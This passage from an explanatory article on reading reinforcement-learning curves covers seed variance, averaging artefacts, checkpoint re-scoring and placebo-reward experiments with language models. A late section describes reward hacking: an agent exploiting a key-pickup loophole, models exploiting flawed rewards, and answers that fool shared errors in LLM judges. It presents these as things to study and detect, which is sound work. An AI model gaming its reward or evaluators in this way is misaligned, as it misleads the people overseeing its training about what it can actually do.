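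In 78% of cases, performance dropped at the break rather than jumping after a plateau. In more than 80%, it then overtook the extrapolated old curve within 50 exercises. Donner and Hardy interpret this as people switching to a strategy that is worse at first and better in the long run.

One reason for caution is that most of the learning was smooth. After Donner and Hardy subtracted measurement noise, a single power law explained 86% of the variation in individual performance, and the chains raised this to 91%. Their procedure also found breaks in 18% of simulated curves that had none, which is too few to explain the whole result but enough to make any one person's break uncertain. They also inferred the strategies from the scores, without observing what anyone did differently.

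Scores can also lag behind knowledge. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) describes mice that had to lick for water after one tone and hold back after another. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better in occasional trials with no water available than in rewarded trials. They had learned the difference quickly and at similar speeds, but when water was available they took longer to show it, and the time they took varied more. Rats and ferrets behaved in nearly the same way on other tasks.

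Moore and Kuchibhotla also found that the timing of the mice's licks changed well before their errors did. Similarly, a reward curve from training episodes can lag behind what an agent has learned, because the agent still makes exploratory moves.

### Aligning the curves at the jump

If learners jump in performance at different times, a researcher can align their curves at the jump before averaging them. Psychologists call the result a backward learning curve. Smith and Ell demonstrated it on 50 simulated learners who each jumped from about 50% correct to nearly 100%. The backward curve showed this sudden change, while the ordinary average rose gradually over 100 blocks of six trials.

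They then applied the method to people who had to discover a simple rule for sorting striped patterns into two categories. They aligned each person's curve at the first block of a long run with at least 83% correct. At that point, accuracy rose by 40 percentage points from one six-trial block to the next. It averaged 56% before the rise and 97% after it. A similar experiment with rectangles gave a rise of 38 points.

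The alignment creates part of such a jump by itself. The block just before the criterion must be a poor one, or the good run would have started earlier, and the block at the criterion must be a good one. If the criterion is at least five correct answers out of six, a person who always has a 75% chance of being right averages 59% in the block before it and 89% in the block that meets it, an apparent jump of 30 points without any learning.

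Smith and Ell dealt with this by simulating 676 combinations of ability before and after the criterion, each 10,000 times, and requiring the good run to last for 20 blocks. They concluded that nearly all of the human jump was real. The required length matters because the learner with a constant 75% would sustain a good run for 20 blocks only about four times in a million attempts.

Smith and Ell's further conclusion, that people do not follow a gradient in such tasks at all, is less secure. They simulated several models that learn gradually by gradient descent, including one called ALCOVE with 8,960 settings, and none reproduced the human jumps. However, the agent with two rooms and three parameters follows its gradient exactly, and its mean success rate can still pause near 50% and then jump. The simulations are therefore evidence against those particular models more than against gradual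 learning in general.

Reinforcement-learning researchers can use backward curves in the same way, as Liu and Borisyuk did when they aligned their maze agents' curves at the point where each reached a threshold. The aligned average shows how sharp a typical jump is, but it does not show when the jumps occurred, and it excludes every run that never reached the threshold. A list of onset times, along with the number of runs that never jumped, provides this missing information.

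### A hundred runs on each task

Henderson and colleagues (2018) are often cited for how differently supposedly identical reinforcement-learning agents can turn out. In 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* proposed reporting the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, with a confidence interval. The interquartile mean became one of the field's most popular summaries.

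Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much individual runs differ, using 59 tasks in which simulated bodies have to walk, balance or reach for something. On each task they trained 100 agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and another 100 with the algorithm SAC, for a total of 11,800 runs. The PPO runs lasted 10 million steps and the SAC runs 1 million. Within each group of 100, only the seed differed.

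Each run's score was its mean return over all its training episodes. An agent whose return jumps late in training therefore gets a low score, even if its final return is very high. Differences between scores reflect both how soon and how much the agents learned.

The 100 scores formed roughly a bell curve on some tasks, but on others they had a long tail on one side or two separate peaks. Tanaka and Mahmood used the Shapiro–Wilk test to check each set of scores for departures from a normal distribution. Only about 32% of the sets passed, whereas about 95% should have if all of them had been normal.

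The clearest case was PPO on the pendulum-swingup task. About 30% of the runs failed, with scores near zero, while the rest formed a second group well above them. Researchers often draw a band of one standard deviation on either side of the mean and treat it as the range of typical results, but here the band included none of the failed runs.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a share *q* of runs scores 0 and every other run scores *s*. The mean is (1 − *q*)*s* and the standard deviation is *s*√(*q*(1 − *q*)), so the band's lower edge is

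*s* [(1 − *q*) − √(*q*(1 − *q*))]

The lower end of the band is above zero whenever *q*, the share of failed runs, is less than one half, so the band excludes every failed run. With *q* at 30%, the band runs from 0.24*s* to 1.16*s*, and its upper end is higher than any agent scored.

The interquartile mean hides failures even more than the ordinary mean does. With 100 runs on one task, it drops the lowest 25 scores and the highest 25. If 30 runs fail and score 0 while the other 70 score *s*, only five failures remain in the middle 50, so the interquartile mean is 0.9*s*, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.7*s*. If 25 or fewer runs fail, the failures don't affect the interquartile mean.

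The learning curves had the same problem. On pendulum-swingup, the mean curve ran between the successful and failed runs and matched none of them. A reader would see slow, partial learning, when most agents had learned the task and some hadn't.

### Uncertainty about the mean and spread between runs

A shaded band around a mean curve can show either a confidence interval for the mean or the spread of the runs. The confidence interval indicates where the average of a very large number of runs would probably lie, while the spread describes how far apart the individual runs are. More runs make the confidence interval narrower, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* runs, but leave the spread about the same.

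For example, suppose 70% of runs score 800 and 30% score 0:

| | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 560 | 560 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 487 to 633 | 553 to 567 |
| Mean plus or minus one standard deviation | about 190 to 930 | about 190 to 930 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0 to 800 | 0 to 800 |

With 10,000 runs, the confidence interval is very narrow and contains none of the individual runs. It is still useful for deciding which of two algorithms has the higher average. But whether the training "would do so again" on the next run depends on the spread of the runs. Here the next run has a 30% chance of failing, however many runs are averaged.

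Tanaka and Mahmood recommend measuring spread as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of possible returns. When that range is unknown, they use the lowest and highest returns in their experiments. In their tests of supervised image classification, this figure was never above 5%. For reinforcement learning, it averaged 29% with PPO and 20% with SAC over 21 tasks. With TD-MPC, a newer algorithm, it was 12%.

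Tanaka and Mahmood chose those 21 tasks from a set of 48 by removing every task on which at least one of four algorithms had practically failed. Even TD-MPC did badly on 17 of the 48. They removed the failed tasks because agents that all fail tend to score alike, so complete failure would count as consistency. A small spread is therefore reassuring only if the typical score is also good.

A comparison can be clear even when the spread is large. On five Atari games, the average spread was 17% for DQN and 14% for Rainbow. But Rainbow's near-worst runs generally did better than DQN's near-best ones, so the choice of seeds hardly affects which algorithm looks better.

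### Highlighting individual runs

Tanaka and Mahmood propose a way to plot the curves that they call run-wise percentile highlighting. They rank the runs by score and draw those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles in bold, with the others faint in the background. Each bold line shows one agent's complete history, so any jump appears at full height and at the step where it happened.

This differs from plotting the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles separately at every step, where the median line can pass from one agent to another during training. In the example of the ten agents, the median would stay at 10% until half of the agents had jumped, then climb to 60% at around 5 million steps. This curve looks like one a real agent could produce, but the gap between the outer percentiles would suggest that success varied widely at each step, without showing that each agent jumped just once.

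Run-wise highlighting also has a weakness: it ranks runs by their average return, so runs with very different curves can get the same rank. An agent that scores nothing for the first fifth of a run and then jumps to a return of 500 averages 400 over the whole run. So does an agent that scores nothing for the first three fifths and then jumps to 1,000. The run at the 50th percentile may therefore have a typical score but not a typical shape, so readers should look at the faint lines as well.

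The method also needs enough runs to include the extremes. With ten runs, there is about a 60% chance that none comes from the worst 5%, and with 100 runs the chance is less than 1%. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge this limitation, especially for large language models, where a single run is already expensive. Even with only five runs, they prefer to plot every curve, because the individual curves show more than a mean with a shaded band.

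Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, which covers a chosen share of all possible runs with a stated confidence and is wider when there are few runs. Tanaka and Mahmood consider it rigorous but harder to interpret. With a hundred runs, the two approaches give similar ranges. With five, the tolerance interval has the advantage of showing how little can be inferred from them about the worst cases.

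### Three seeds compared with twenty

Most researchers can't do a hundred runs. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured what they would have found with fewer. CRAX is a set of simulated tasks in which an agent has to earn reward while keeping some cost low, for example by steering around hazards. The researchers trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, for 500 million steps per run.

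Averaged over the tasks, half the width of the final score's 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the algorithms' bands overlapped for most of training, so the curves could not show which algorithm was better.

Much of this early improvement comes from the formula for the interval. The half-width of a 95% confidence interval is usually *ts*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the *n* runs and *t* corrects for how poorly a few runs estimate it. For three runs *t* is 4.3, and for five it is 2.8. Going from three runs to five therefore halves the interval even if *s* stays the same.

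On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, and a reader could not have told from their interval that the next 17 would differ.

If scores follow a normal distribution, three runs give a narrower interval than twenty only about 3 or 4 times in 100. This happens much more often when agents occasionally fail. If one run in five fails, three runs all succeed 51% of the time, and their interval then reflects only the small differences between successful agents. Twenty runs include at least one failure 99% of the time. Tomilin and colleagues report that agents occasionally failed to learn a useful policy on the hardest tasks, where the interval was still about 30% of the mean with 20 seeds.

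Counting the runs that jump has the same limitation. If an agent makes the jump in three runs out of three, the true share of runs that jump could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Ten out of ten runs raise this lower limit to 74%, and a hundred out of a hundred raise it to 97%. Three matching curves are good evidence that the first jump was not a fluke, but weak evidence that training reliably produces it.

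### When two averaged curves move together

Averaging can also make two quantities appear more closely related than they are. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn about this when discussing "entropy collapse". The entropy of a language model's policy measures how widely it spreads probability over possible outputs. Many researchers have noticed that accuracy stops rising when entropy becomes low, and have tried to keep entropy up so that learning continues.

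When Jia and colleagues averaged 12 training runs, they saw the familiar pattern of accuracy levelling off as entropy fell. They point out that averaging can make weak or inconsistent trends look robust. If entropy and accuracy are closely tied, the relation should also appear within individual runs.

Averaged curves can be perfectly correlated even when the changes within each run are unrelated. Suppose that in each of many runs accuracy jumps once and entropy drops once, at independent random times that are equally likely to fall anywhere in training. Average accuracy then rises in a straight line while average entropy falls in one, so their correlation is −1. Yet in half of the runs accuracy jumps before entropy drops, so in those runs the drop can't have caused the jump.

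A better check is to measure, in every run, how many training updates separate the drop in entropy from the jump. If low entropy caused the jump, the drop should nearly always come first, probably by a similar number of updates. The same check would help with any hidden measure of progress that is supposed to precede a jump.

Jia and colleagues also plotted entropy separately for five training methods, and the curves differed considerably. This only partly supports their warning, because the curves come from different algorithms and so cannot show how much repeated runs of one algorithm would vary. They call the plot a descriptive comparison.

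More direct evidence comes from an experiment with three runs of one model. One run used ordinary training throughout. The other two used different methods to encourage higher entropy for the first 500 updates, then returned to ordinary training for another 500. Both methods raised entropy, but neither led to higher final accuracy than ordinary training. With one run per condition, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but the result counts against the idea that an early increase in entropy is enough to produce a large benefit.

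### A repeatable jump can still have the wrong name

Repeated runs can show that a jump in reward recurs, but not what the agent learned when it happened. If touring the room along its walls is easier to learn than fetching the key on purpose, the agent may learn the tour with every seed. Twenty runs would then produce twenty similar jumps, and it would be wrong to report that any of the agents had "learned to fetch the key."

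In the cheese experiment, for example, many mice settled for a while on a policy of heading for the corner, and someone who saw only the reward might have concluded that they had half learned to find cheese. Running more seeds would have made the plateau more certain but would not have corrected that conclusion.

Agents from repeated runs may also have learned different strategies despite matching reward curves, with some fetching the key and others moving along the walls. A researcher who films only the best run and averages the rewards of the others has checked only one agent's strategy.

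Repeated runs also use the same settings, so adding more of them can't show whether a ranking of algorithms depends on those settings. Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering one PPO setting, the limit on the size of each policy update, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three algorithms on Point Push from between 25 and 34 to about 81. This put them ahead of FOCOPS, an algorithm that had previously beaten them.

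For the same reason, a jump that occurs at exactly the same step in every run deserves some suspicion. Chance may play little part in the learning, but a scheduled change in the program, such as a longer time limit or the end of random exploration, would also make every run jump at that step, even if no agent had learned anything new.

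## Re-scoring saved agents and control experiments

Two further tests can answer questions that repeated runs leave open. A researcher can score a saved checkpoint again, which shows how much of the first score was luck. The researcher can also train a comparison agent without the supposed cause of the improvement and see whether it improves anyway.

### An agent that seemed to use memory

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) used both tests on a result that looked settled. The agent must pick up a red ball on a seven-by-seven grid that also contains a green key as a distraction. It sees only the 25 cells in front of it, so the ball is often out of sight. An episode lasts at most 32 steps, and a success at step *t* earns 1 − 0.9*t*/32, so earlier successes earn more.

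One agent used an MLP, a simple network that chooses each action from the current view alone. The other added an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next and so can serve as memory. In a pilot with three seeds, the LSTM agent was ahead by 17 to 42 percentage points on maps it had not trained on. The obvious explanation was that it remembered what it had seen.

Reveron-Fonseca then trained both agents with the same 30 seeds, making 60 runs of 200,000 steps each. On 64 test maps, the LSTM agents succeeded in 84.0% of episodes and the MLP agents in 58.9%. The LSTM agent did better on 29 seeds and tied on the other, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap was 21 to 30 percentage points. This is a very solid result by the standards of repeated runs.

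The study also tested each agent every 10,000 steps by having it play 32 validation maps once each. It counted the agent as having "acquired" the task when two consecutive scores reached 75%, and recorded the step of the second score as the onset time. The scores also had to be 20 points above those of the untrained agent and of a random policy, but these were so low that any score of 75% met this condition. Of the 30 LSTM agents, 26 acquired the task, with a median onset time of 170,000 steps. None of the MLP agents did.

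### Scoring the same checkpoints three more times

Next, Reveron-Fonseca played every saved checkpoint three more times, with the same weights but new random numbers for choosing actions. The averages barely changed, to 83.9% and 58.7%, but the scores of individual agents were less stable. Across the 30 seeds, scores from two replays of the same final agents correlated at 0.81 for the LSTM and 0.70 for the MLP.

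To find out where the differences came from, the study describes each test result as a sum:

*y*ₛₘᵣ = μ + *a*ₛ + *b*ₘ + (*ab*)ₛₘ + *e*ₛₘᵣ

Here *y*ₛₘᵣ is 1 if the agent trained with seed *s* succeeds on map *m* in replay *r*, and 0 if it fails. The overall average is μ, *a*ₛ is how much better or worse that agent is in general, *b*ₘ is how easy the map is for all agents, and (*ab*)ₛₘ is how well this agent performs on this particular map. The last term, *e*ₛₘᵣ, is evaluation noise. Replays make it possible to estimate the noise separately, because only the noise can change when the same weights play the same map again.

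For the MLP agents, the estimated variances were 0.0032 for the seed, 0.0911 for the map, 0.0184 for the combination of the two and 0.1313 for noise. Noise is the largest of these in a single episode, but a test score averages 64 episodes. When all agents play the same maps, the variance between the scores of different seeds is

*V* = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × map)/64 + σ²(noise)/64

which comes to 0.00554. Noise contributes 0.00205 of that, or 37%. For the LSTM agents its share was 16%, and for the paired gap between the two agents it was 25%. Most of the differences in final success were therefore real differences between agents.

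The acquisition verdict was much less reliable. Evaluation noise made up 76% of its variance, and replaying the same checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. The threshold causes this. Suppose an agent is just good enough to pass half of its tests. In five such tests it will pass two in a row 59% of the time, so whether it "acquired" the task is close to a coin toss. Its onset time is just as uncertain. (The 76% is itself a rough estimate, since the data are compatible with no real differences between seeds at all.)

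The same calculation gives the number of seeds a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² *V* / δ²

paired seeds, where *V* is now the variance of the gap from one seed to the next. With one evaluation per run, a 10-point gap in final success needs 11 seeds. A 10-point gap in the share of runs that acquire the task needs 93.

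In this experiment, a 25-point gap in success went with an 87-point gap in the share of runs that acquired the task. Replays are very unlikely to overturn that difference, since 26 runs acquired the task in one group and none did in the other. The verdict was good enough for that comparison, but it is a poor way to tell whether a particular run made the jump and when, which is what people usually want to know from a single curve.

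The best remedy depends on which source of variance is largest. Scoring each checkpoint three times reduces the number of seeds needed from 93 to 46 for the acquisition verdict, but from 11 to 9 for final success. More seeds or replays can't make up for too few maps. With 64 test maps, differences between maps alone give the MLP's estimated success rate on maps in general a margin of error of about ±7 points, even with infinitely many agents.

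Another check is to repeat a training run from the same seed. Reveron-Fonseca did this for the six pilot runs and got bit-identical final weights. This confirms the record of those runs but adds no evidence about how runs from other seeds would turn out.

### Removing memory and adding a clock

The LSTM agent had two other advantages over the MLP agent. Its network was almost four times as large, and it could count steps, which is useful when episodes have a time limit and early successes earn more. Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained comparison agents that had only some of these advantages. Each trained for 300,000 steps on 10 or 20 new seeds and then played each of 64 new maps four times. The table gives the average success rates and the number of runs that acquired the task.

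| Agent | Memory | Knows the time | Success on new maps | Runs that acquired the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | yes | can count steps | 95.0% | 20 of 20 |
| Large MLP with clock | no | yes | 91.7% | 20 of 20 |
| LSTM, state erased at every step, with clock | no | yes | 91.5% | 10 of 10 |
| Small MLP with clock | no | yes | 90.7% | 10 of 10 |
| MLP that sees the last four views, with clock | short | yes | 74.2% | 5 of 10 |
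| LSTM, state erased at every step | no | no | 67.0% | 2 of 20 |
| Large MLP | no | no | 65.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Small MLP | no | no | 61.9% | 0 of 10 |

The "clock" is a single extra input, the current step divided by 32. With it, an MLP the same size as the LSTM scored 3.3 points below it (confidence interval 0.9 to 6.0). The plan, written before these runs, had required the LSTM to lead by at least 15 points. On these maps the LSTM led the original small MLP by 34 points. Network size accounted for 9% of that lead and the clock for 78%, leaving 13% for anything else the LSTM did.

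The agent needed to carry information from one step to the next, but this was mostly the time. Erasing the LSTM's state before every step lowered the score by 28 points. When the LSTM with the erased state also received the clock, it regained 24 points. Without this second experiment, the drop would have looked like strong evidence that the agent remembered the scene. Reveron-Fonseca could also predict the current step from the LSTM's internal state with a linear formula, which explained 84% of the variance after training, compared with 52% before.

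The proposed reason is that the training algorithm relies on an estimate of how much reward is still to come. The same view is followed by more reward early in an episode than late, and an agent that can't tell the two cases apart has to estimate their average, which makes its training signal less accurate. Nobody has tested this explanation with a reward that doesn't depend on time.

The table also shows how a control can mislead. The agent that saw the last four views had the same clock as the large MLP and more information, yet it scored 17.5 points lower. A comparison agent's low score may mean only that the agent was hard to train. The score also depends on the training settings. The study tried three learning rates for the large MLP with the clock and kept the one with the best average score over all of training, 0.62. The worst rate averaged only 0.12, and if the study had used it,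 the LSTM's advantage would still have looked like the result of memory.

These results come from one task, one training algorithm and very small networks. Reveron-Fonseca added three of the comparison agents after seeing some of the results: the large MLP without a clock and the two other memoryless agents with a clock. The size of the clock's effect probably depends on the time limit and on how quickly the reward shrinks.

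### Which policy was really the best?

Re-scoring can also show whether a run's reported policy was its best. Training software usually returns either the last policy or the one that scored best during training. Echevarrieta and colleagues measured how good these choices are on seven simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk. They trained agents with PPO, using 30 seeds per task, and scored the policies produced during each run from the same 500 starting states.

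They used these reference scores to judge three rules for choosing a policy. The first takes the last policy. The second takes the policy with the best average over the 50 most recent training episodes. The third takes the policy with the best average over five separate test episodes, with tests spaced so that they use about a fifth as many resources as training.

Performance often fell during training. To measure this, the study compares the current policy with the best one so far:

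degradation = (best − current) / (best − the lower of current and average so far)

If the best policy had a return of 100, the average policy so far 60 and the current one 80, degradation would be 20/40, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the current policy is the best so far, and 1 means it is no better than average. Median degradation ranged from 0.02 on the spacecraft task to 0.44 on one of the walking tasks, so the last policy was a safe choice on some tasks but a poor one on others.

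Echevarrieta and colleagues do not directly count how often the policy that looked best in training was not the best one the run had found, but their comparisons between rules give a lower limit of about 66%. That is how often the policy chosen by separate tests beat the one chosen from training episodes. Separate tests were also far from perfect, since the other rule chose a better policy in about a quarter of their comparisons.

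The losses were usually small. On a scale from 0 for the worst policy seen to 1 for the best, the median chosen policy scored above 0.75 in 61 of 63 combinations of task, stage of training and rule. Separate tests mattered most when performance had fallen. The policy chosen using them beat the last policy in 66% of cases where degradation was below 0.25 and in all cases where it was above 0.75.

The study also compared the usual reward curves, which are based on training episodes, with the reference scores. The training curves were smoother and often kept rising where the real return had dropped. Some drops appeared late or only faintly. Averaging over more training episodes, which included more of the older policies, made the estimates worse on two of the tasks. A smooth rise in training reward can therefore hide a policy that improved, collapsed and recovered.

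Five test episodes were enough to track the real return closely on these tasks. The ranking of policies from five starting states had an average correlation of 0.84 to 0.98 with the ranking from 500, depending on the task. Five episodes would be too few in the room with the key and the door, because they can produce only six different success rates.

### Training with a placebo

A control experiment can also replace the real reward with one that does not depend on the agent's actions, much like a placebo in a drug trial.

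Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this with language models that solve mathematics problems. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in a test called MATH-500. Then they trained it with GRPO for 300 training updates, using five different rewards:

| An answer earns 1 if it... | Gain on MATH-500 |
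|---|---|
| is correct | 29.1 points |
| matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| wins a coin toss | 21.4 points |
| contains a result in the required format | 13.8 points |

When a coin toss decides the reward, the average reward stays at 50% however good the model becomes. The reward curve of that run would be flat apart from noise, so only separate tests could reveal the model's 21-point gain in accuracy.

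If the effects simply add up, information about which answers were correct contributed less than 8 of the 29 points, and random rewards could produce the rest. The result held when Shao and colleagues changed the chance of a reward to 70%, 30% or 0.1%. In each case, accuracy fluctuated for a while and then rose, eventually by 15 to 20 points. With no rewards, it did not change. Even a plateau followed by a clear rise can therefore occur with a reward that carries no information about the task.

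But the effect depended on the model and the test. Random rewards did little for most models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, and made some of them worse. The problems in the 2025 AIME competition were newer than the models' training data. On those problems, rewarding correctness had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues conclude that large gains on Qwen models can occur without "genuine capability improvements".

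### Why random rewards might help

It is surprising that random rewards help at all, because GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average. If most of the answers it makes more likely are correct, so are most of the answers it makes less likely, and the effects should cancel on average.

Shao and colleagues suggest that training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more likely to do something useful it already did, which was to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. It was right in 61% of those answers and 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this alone would have raised the overall accuracy by 10 points, about half of the gain.

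They also made the model begin every answer by saying that it would use Python, which raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered accuracy by 19 points for the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers were worse with code than without it. The habit therefore improved scores in one model, but this does not explain why random rewards strengthened the habit.

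Shao and colleagues suggest that the gain from random rewards comes from clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change the probability of each token. The limit is relative, typically 20%, so a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This might favour what the model already does often. When they switched clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though some of those runs still improved by chance.

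Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and found nearly the opposite. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its effect on an update was at least 17 times smaller than that of the random rewards. This calculation is not conclusive, because random effects partly cancel over many updates. Over 300 independent updates, they would add up to about 17 times the effect of a single update, while a constant bias would add up to 300 times, so the two could end up about equal. The runs are better evidence, but both groups found that training without clipping varied a lot from run to run.

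Chen and colleagues think a model's strength matters more. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, previously trained on a stronger model's answers, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates of random rewards, then collapsed around update 150 when training became unstable. It also improved with clipping on. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped benefiting when the training problems were harder.

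Their explanation compares random rewards with correct ones. If *c* of a model's *G* attempts at a problem are correct, random rewards lose, on average,

*c*(*G* − *c*) / *G*

of the encouragement that correct attempts should have received. With 16 attempts, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. A strong model therefore loses less. But the formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 attempts are correct, so it does not favour strong models in general. It is also equal to all the encouragement that correct rewards would have given. Random rewards leave an average of zero, which may explain why strong models suffer little harm but not why they improve.

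A different explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newly made test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Training with random rewards might therefore have helped the model recall answers. Chen and colleagues reply that the smaller Qwen model may have seen the test too and still did not improve much, which suggests that having seen the test is not enough. Their results don't show that a model can improve without having seen it, because their Llama model came from models that also showed signs of having seen the test.

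The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around each question, made the original Qwen models much worse, so part of the gain from training could come from getting used to the template. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt unrelated to the task raised the untrained model's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as 300 updates with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good standard prompt. That comparison takes much less compute than another training run and would catch some of the same false conclusions.

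### The same random rewards, given to two models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test so far in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used computer-generated arithmetic problems, which the models could not have memorised. They compared two saved copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training on text and one from slightly later, after training on more carefully chosen material had begun. Each copy generated a set of answers, and the researchers assigned rewards at random. They then trained both copies on each set, so that every comparison was between copies trained on the same answers with the same rewards. There were 16 runs of each kind, with 500 updates per run.

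| Answers written by | Copy trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| earlier copy | earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| earlier copy | later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| later copy | earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| later copy | later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from either set. Both copies received the same answers, so the difference must come from the models. The problems were new, so leaked test questions cannot be the only reason that random rewards help.

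The second row also shows how misleading one run can be. The best run gained 66.5 points, but the average across all 16 was 4.5, so the other 15 averaged only about 0.4. In the last row, the gain was more widespread, with the runs other than the best averaging about 12 points.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, every score in all 32 runs stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contains no mathematics, but it may prompt the model to produce its usual mathematical reasoning, which rewards given by chance can strengthen.

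*Checking the Checkers* considers the cause of these gains an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A placebo run is informative only about the model and test used in it. Random rewards that do nothing for OLMo may still raise Qwen's scores, and two copies of the same model saved shortly apart may respond quite differently. A placebo also needs as many repeats as the real training, because a few lucky runs can account for most of its average effect.

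### Rewards earned without doing the task

The reward can also rise when performance on the intended task has not improved. Suppose the room's programmer adds a reward of 0.1 for picking up the key, to encourage the agent to fetch it, and the key returns to its corner after each pickup. An agent that picks up the key once and opens the door earns 1.1. An agent that steps on and off the key's square for 50 moves can pick it up 25 times and earn 2.5. An agent that switches from the first behavior to the second more than doubles its return but no longer opens the door.

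This is called reward hacking or reward gaming, and it can easily produce a plateau and a late jump. An agent has to find the loophole by chance before training can reinforce it, and this can take as long, and vary as randomly, as finding a first real success. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a policy too weak to produce the triggering behaviour cannot exploit the loophole. In one experiment it covers, Llama-3.1-8B did not exploit a flawed reward even after researchers primed it to, while Qwen models of similar size did. A sudden rise may therefore mean that the agent has become capable enough to exploit a loophole.

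Reward can rise quickly when a model can already produce the rewarded behaviour. Shao and colleagues tested a deliberately bad reward, given for any answer that contained the word "python", right or wrong. Within 20 updates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers, so the reward was almost at its maximum however many answers were correct. The model did improve at mathematics, because using code happened to help it, but most other models trained on this reward improved little.

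The problem is harder to spot when another language model does the scoring, as in much of the training that makes chatbots helpful. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe a judge's score for an answer as

score = quality + offset + error

The offset is the same for all answers to one question, so it does not affect which of them wins. The error differs from answer to answer, and a search for high scores finds answers with large errors as well as good ones. If σ is the typical size of the error, then choosing the best-scoring of *K* answers overstates the winner's quality by no more than about

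σ √(2 ln *K*)

on average, apart from the offset. This is the same effect that makes the best of many checkpoints look too good. If all the answers are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises the winner's excess from about 2.5σ to 3.9σ, even though there is no better answer to find.

Re-scoring with the same judge does not help, because these errors are not evaluation noise. If the judge likes long answers, it will like them again the second time. Averaging several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. For *J* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

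σ² (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*)

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance by 40%, and adding more judges can never reduce it by more than half. Looking for disagreement among the judges also doesn't reveal the error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that one cannot distinguish a mistake all the judges make from real quality using their scores alone, because both raise every score in the same way.

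Finding the error that the judges share requires an outside measure, such as a program that checks the final answer. That measure may have its own errors, which then look like errors shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to those of the judges. Their results apply to choosing among answers when the judge's errors have known limits. During training, the policy changes and may find kinds of answers for which those limits no longer hold, so the formulas can't reliably predict how much a trained model will cheat.

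The most useful check on a reward curve is to score the saved checkpoints from before and after the jump on something that played no part in training. In the room, this could be how often the door opens. If the return doubles and the door opens less often, the agent has found a loophole. The matching control experiment is to close the loophole, here by rewarding the key only once per episode, and train again with the same seeds. If the jump came from the loophole, it should disappear from the new runs. Testing the old checkpoints under the new rule takes less compute, but it cannot show what the agent would have learned without the loophole.

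## Reported cases of a strategy emerging late in training

Three of the best-known reports of a strategy emerging late in training involve simulated agents playing hide-and-seek, a language model solving mathematics problems, and programs setting prices. Each report included a reward curve, but most of the later debate was about the other evidence.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared an area with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could grab the boxes and ramps or lock them in place. Each episode lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. At each step after that, the hiders received a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and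 −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. Neither team received a reward for using boxes or ramps.

The agents went through six stages:

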